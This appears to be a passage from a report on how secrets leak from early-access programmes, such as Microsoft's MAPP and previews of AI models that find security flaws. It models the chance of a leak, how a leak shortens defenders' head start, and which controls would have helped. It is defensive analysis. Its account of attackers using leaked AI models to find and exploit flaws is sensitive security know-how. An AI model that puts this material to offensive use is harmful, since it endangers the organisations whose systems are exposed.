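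Luigi Auriemma, the researcher who had found the flaw, recognised his own work in the code. He had edited one packet of data by hand before submitting it to the Zero Day Initiative, which passed it to Microsoft, and the same packet appeared on a Chinese website. He concluded that the leak had come from Microsoft, probably through MAPP, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft partnership gives the boot to Chinese security firm*. In May, Wee (2012) announced in *MAPP Update* that Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese network security company, had breached its secrecy agreement and that Microsoft had removed it from the programme. Microsoft would not explain how it had identified the company or exactly what DPTech had done, according to Network Computing's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor After Windows Exploit Leak*.

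Microsoft also strengthened its controls that month, but in 2021 it suspected at least two other Chinese partners of leaking information about flaws in its Exchange email servers before a worldwide hacking campaign. In the summer of 2025, attackers used flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency that looks after American nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state and investigated whether a MAPP partner had tipped them off.

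Nobody has publicly established that a partner leaked the flaws. In a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, Microsoft spokesman David Cuddy said there were "multiple working theories on the cause". The attackers could have found the flaws themselves or heard of them elsewhere. Microsoft nevertheless stopped sending sample attack code to partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. Those partners would get only a general written description, at the same time as the fix.

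The restriction was aimed mainly at China and its 48-hour reporting rule. If the rule covers flaws that a company learns of from Microsoft, a partner with five days' notice would have to report a flaw to the ministry about three days before the public knew of it. With six hours' notice, the deadline would fall 42 hours after Microsoft had published the fix. The partner could still report the flaw at once, but it could also comply with the law by waiting until the flaw was public.

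Under its published rules, Microsoft now gives such partners six hours of early access, slightly more than the limit it described in 2025. Other partners can get 24 hours, and those with a good record can get five days. A small invited group helps to test the guidance. Partners must report after 10 days on the quality of the information, and after 30 days on which flaws they have protected customers against. Companies that make penetration testing tools cannot join. Microsoft still lists Chinese members, including Alibaba, Antiy and Baidu, so it has reduced what they can leak without cutting off the customers they protect.

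Microsoft's test is whether a law obliges the partner to share what it learns. This is better targeted than the American export directive of June 2026, which barred foreigners from two Claude models regardless of their circumstances. But the test does not prevent leaks by a dishonest employee in a country with no such law.

### PHP, October 2026

A leak can cause trouble even if it includes no technical details. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would work out what they were before website owners could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation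 and others temporarily limited access to their own sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026).

By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK had found no reports of mass attacks. Closing part of a website for a few days also does harm, even if it prevents greater harm.

The case suggests that it has become riskier to announce that a product has a flaw before there is a fix, as Project Zero does. When finding a flaw took an expert months, knowing the product's name was little help to an attacker. An attacker can now point a capable model at that product and leave it running, and knowing that a flaw exists makes the search worth paying for.

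### Two trials that lost their secrets

People who run drug trials guard their interim results closely, but their failure to do so in two cases is relevant to the idea of giving early access programmes an outside monitoring committee.

Sidney Gilman, a neurologist at the University of Michigan, chaired the committee that monitored safety in a trial of bapineuzumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Elan and Wyeth were developing. He also earned money by advising investors. In July 2008, he passed disappointing trial results to Mathew Martoma, a portfolio manager at the hedge fund SAC Capital, before the companies announced them. The fund sold its shares in both companies and bet that their prices would fall. The US Securities and Exchange Commission put the profits and avoided losses at $276 million. A jury convicted Martoma in 2014, and a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison. Prosecutors did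 not charge Gilman, who testified against Martoma.

Gilman did not work for Elan or Wyeth, so he was independent in the sense that usually matters for a monitoring committee, but he was not independent of people who would pay for what he knew. A committee that reads incident reports from every partner in an AI programme would hold equally valuable information. It would know which large companies had serious flaws they could not fix, and a trader could use this to bet against their shares. Its members should have to give up paid work for investors while they serve. Banks that join a programme need a similar barrier between their security staff and their traders.

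Orexigen itself released data from the LIGHT trial, which was testing whether its weight-loss drug Contrave raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. In March 2015, with the trial still running, the company published an early result in a securities filing about a patent. The drug seemed to protect the heart, because 35 people taking it had suffered a heart attack or stroke or died of heart disease or a related cause, compared with 59 taking a placebo.

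That impression did not last to the halfway mark, when the totals were 102 and 90, as Nissen and colleagues, who ran the trial, reported in 2016. Between the two checks, the people on the drug had done slightly worse, with 55 events against 43. The researchers ended the trial early because of the release, so it never provided the reliable answer it was meant to.

Orexigen was in the developer's position, so no control on partners would have stopped it. An AI company might be just as tempted to announce, a month into a preview, that its model had caused no accidents. If partners believed the announcement, they might relax their precautions, and the rest of the preview would test the model under different conditions. Setting the reporting dates in advance would help, as long as the developer could still issue an urgent warning.

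### The chance of at least one leak

Suppose each of *n* partners has the same chance, *p*, of leaking during a month, and that one partner's leak has no bearing on another's. The chance that at least one of them leaks within *t* months is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* × *t*)

If *p* is 0.5%, for illustration, and the head start lasts three months, 50 partners give 150 partner-months, and the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995^150, or about 53%. With 200 partners, the number Glasswing reached in June, there are 600 partner-months and the chance is about 95%. The length of access matters as much as the number of partners here, so 50 partners who keep a model for a year are as likely to leak it as 200 who keep it for three months. To hold the three-month risk for 200 partners below 10%, each partner could leak the model no more than about once in 475 years on average.

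MAPP's record suggests that 0.5% may be too high. Counting DPTech, the two firms suspected in 2021 and one possible leak in 2025, the programme has had four leaks in about 17 years. If it had 80 members on average (an assumed figure), that is about one leak for every 4,000 partner-months, or 0.025% a month. At that rate, the chance of a leak over three months would be about 4% with 50 partners and 14% with 200. However, some leaks may have gone unnoticed, and Microsoft's partners hold each secret for a few days at most. An AI partner may have a model for months, with many employees using it every day. In the one large programme with a reported leak, the leak happened in less than a day.

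Partners' risks are also not independent, because partners hire the same contractors, rent the same cloud services and recruit one another's staff. Suppose 50 partners rely on five contractors, ten partners to each, and that leaks come only through contractors, each with a 0.5% monthly chance of leaking. Each partner's monthly risk is still 0.5%, but the chance of at least one leak in three months is about 7%, down from 53% if the partners' risks were independent. However, each leak now exposes ten partners at once, so a developer that looks only at the chance of at least one leak could be falsely reassured.

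Glasswing partners agreed to share information with one another where they could, so an intruder at one company might read about flaws in another's products. Publicity also raises the risk at every partner on the same day. Organisations that join later tend to have weaker security. If the first 50 partners each have a monthly leak risk of 0.5% and the next 150 each have 1%, the chance of at least one leak over three months is more than 99%, compared with 95% if all 200 had a risk of 0.5%.

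### What a leak does to the head start

When Landolt and colleagues calculate the best head start, they assume that attackers never get the new model early. The table shows how long attackers would have to wait on average if they could get it early, given the same 0.5% monthly risk and a planned head start of three months.

| | 50 partners | 200 partners |
|---|---|---|
| If every leak gives attackers the model | 2.1 months | 0.9 months |
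| If one leak in ten does | 2.9 months | 2.6 months |

In the worse case, going from 50 to 200 partners cuts the average head start by more than half. Four times as many organisations would be searching for flaws, but their combined time before attackers caught up would less than double, from about 105 partner-months to 190. If only one leak in ten reaches attackers, the total grows about three and a half times, and admitting more partners looks much more worthwhile. The developer therefore needs to know how likely a leak is and who is likely to receive it, since a leak to hobbyists building websites does not end the head start, but posting the weights on a public forum does.

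These averages treat every leak as permanent, which is too pessimistic for hosted models. Suppose attackers had been the ones using Mythos Preview for two weeks in April before losing access. On Landolt and colleagues' estimates, they would have had about a 52% chance of finding a particular flaw in that time but only an 8% chance of also finishing an exploit. But they could have searched for many flaws at once and kept whatever they found, so fast detection limits the damage without restoring the original head start.

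### Which remedies would have worked

| Case | Measures that would probably have helped |
|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Hosted access instead of a file |
| Mistral, 2024 | Hosted access, with a marked copy to trace the source |
| Sora, 2024 | Named accounts with usage limits, and better treatment of testers |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Audits of contractors, named accounts and short-lived credentials |
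| Remote Desktop, 2012 | Less detail, with a marked copy for each partner |
| SharePoint, 2025 | Less detail and shorter notice, if a partner was the source |
| PHP, 2026 | Telling fewer people, and having an emergency release ready |
| Bapineuzumab, 2008 | A ban on paid work for investors |
| LIGHT, 2015 | Fixed reporting dates that bind the company too |

The most dependable way to prevent leaks is to give partners less, because they can't leak what they don't have. Hosted access does this, as does Anthropic's scheme for sending customers a list of flaws in their own code without letting them query the model. But early notice is often less useful without detail. Van Horenbeeck explained that without MAPP's guidance, security firms would have to guess which features of a file made it dangerous, and their products would miss attacks. When Microsoft began giving its Chinese partners only a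 general description, their products probably became somewhat worse at protecting customers.

Staggered notice limits how long each partner holds a secret it could leak. Microsoft gives partners with a good record more time, which makes sense when they all do roughly the same job. This rule fits AI models less well, because a water company with weak security may need more time than a software company to find and repair its flaws. A developer could instead give partners access to a model's abilities in stages. The water company could start by scanning its own code, and get exploit writing only if it needed it and had shown that it could protect its accounts.

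Marked copies help to find the source of a leak. Auriemma's hand-edited packet worked as one by accident. A developer could deliberately send each partner a report with slightly different wording or a different harmless test file. If the text appeared in public, the differences would show which partner's copy had leaked. The method fails if the leaker rewrites the text, or if attackers use a secret without publishing it, since there is then no copy to compare. To trace unpublished leaks, a developer could give one partner details of a flaw that exists only on a decoy server. Anyone who used that flaw to attack the decoy would have learned about it from that partner. The partner would have to agree to such tests in general terms beforehand, or the deception could damage its trust in the developer.

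Named accounts tie each request to a person, and developers now generally require them for their strongest security models. If the contractor's staff did share accounts, as Hackread reported, named accounts would have made the extra users easier to spot. They would also have helped with Sora, because it is easy to notice when one artist's account suddenly serves people all over the world, and an automatic limit could have blocked the account in minutes.

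Short-lived credentials are useful mainly against theft. The Sora page used fixed login data, according to an analysis by the developer Tibor Blaho, reported by The Decoder. Anthropic's current seven-day limit on some keys would not have helped there, since OpenAI closed the page within hours, but it might have helped a great deal in the Mythos Preview case, which lasted two weeks. A thief who copies a seven-day key at a random moment can use it for three and a half days on average. But a willing insider can hand over the next key, so a developer also needs to tie the key to an approved device.

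Audits of contractors would have addressed the most likely cause of the Mythos Preview leak. They should cover the developer's own suppliers as well as the partners', because companies that help to train and test a model may have access to it before any partner does. An auditor could ask for a list of everyone with access, compare it with the accounts in use and check that people lose access when their work ends. Each layer of subcontractors makes this harder, so a developer can help by forbidding contractors to subcontract without permission.

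Expulsion is the weakest of these measures on its own. Expelling DPTech from MAPP could not take back the leaked code, and it did not prevent the suspected leaks of 2021 and 2025. A company that earns a lot from early access has a strong reason to follow the rules, but the leaker may be an employee who bears none of the company's loss. The threat of expulsion is weaker still for a firm whose government orders it to share. Developers also have to decide what to do when they suspect a partner but have no proof. Microsoft responded by reducing what a whole group of partners received, which avoids accusing an innocent company but penalizes the whole group for a leak that one member may have caused.

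With 200 partners, a developer should prepare for a leak despite these precautions. It could agree with partners beforehand on who will warn them, which unfinished fixes they will release at once, and which services they will restrict until the fixes are ready. Intel and its partners had most of their repairs for Meltdown and Spectre ready when the news broke six days early. PHP's users had no fix ready, and some had to close parts of their websites.
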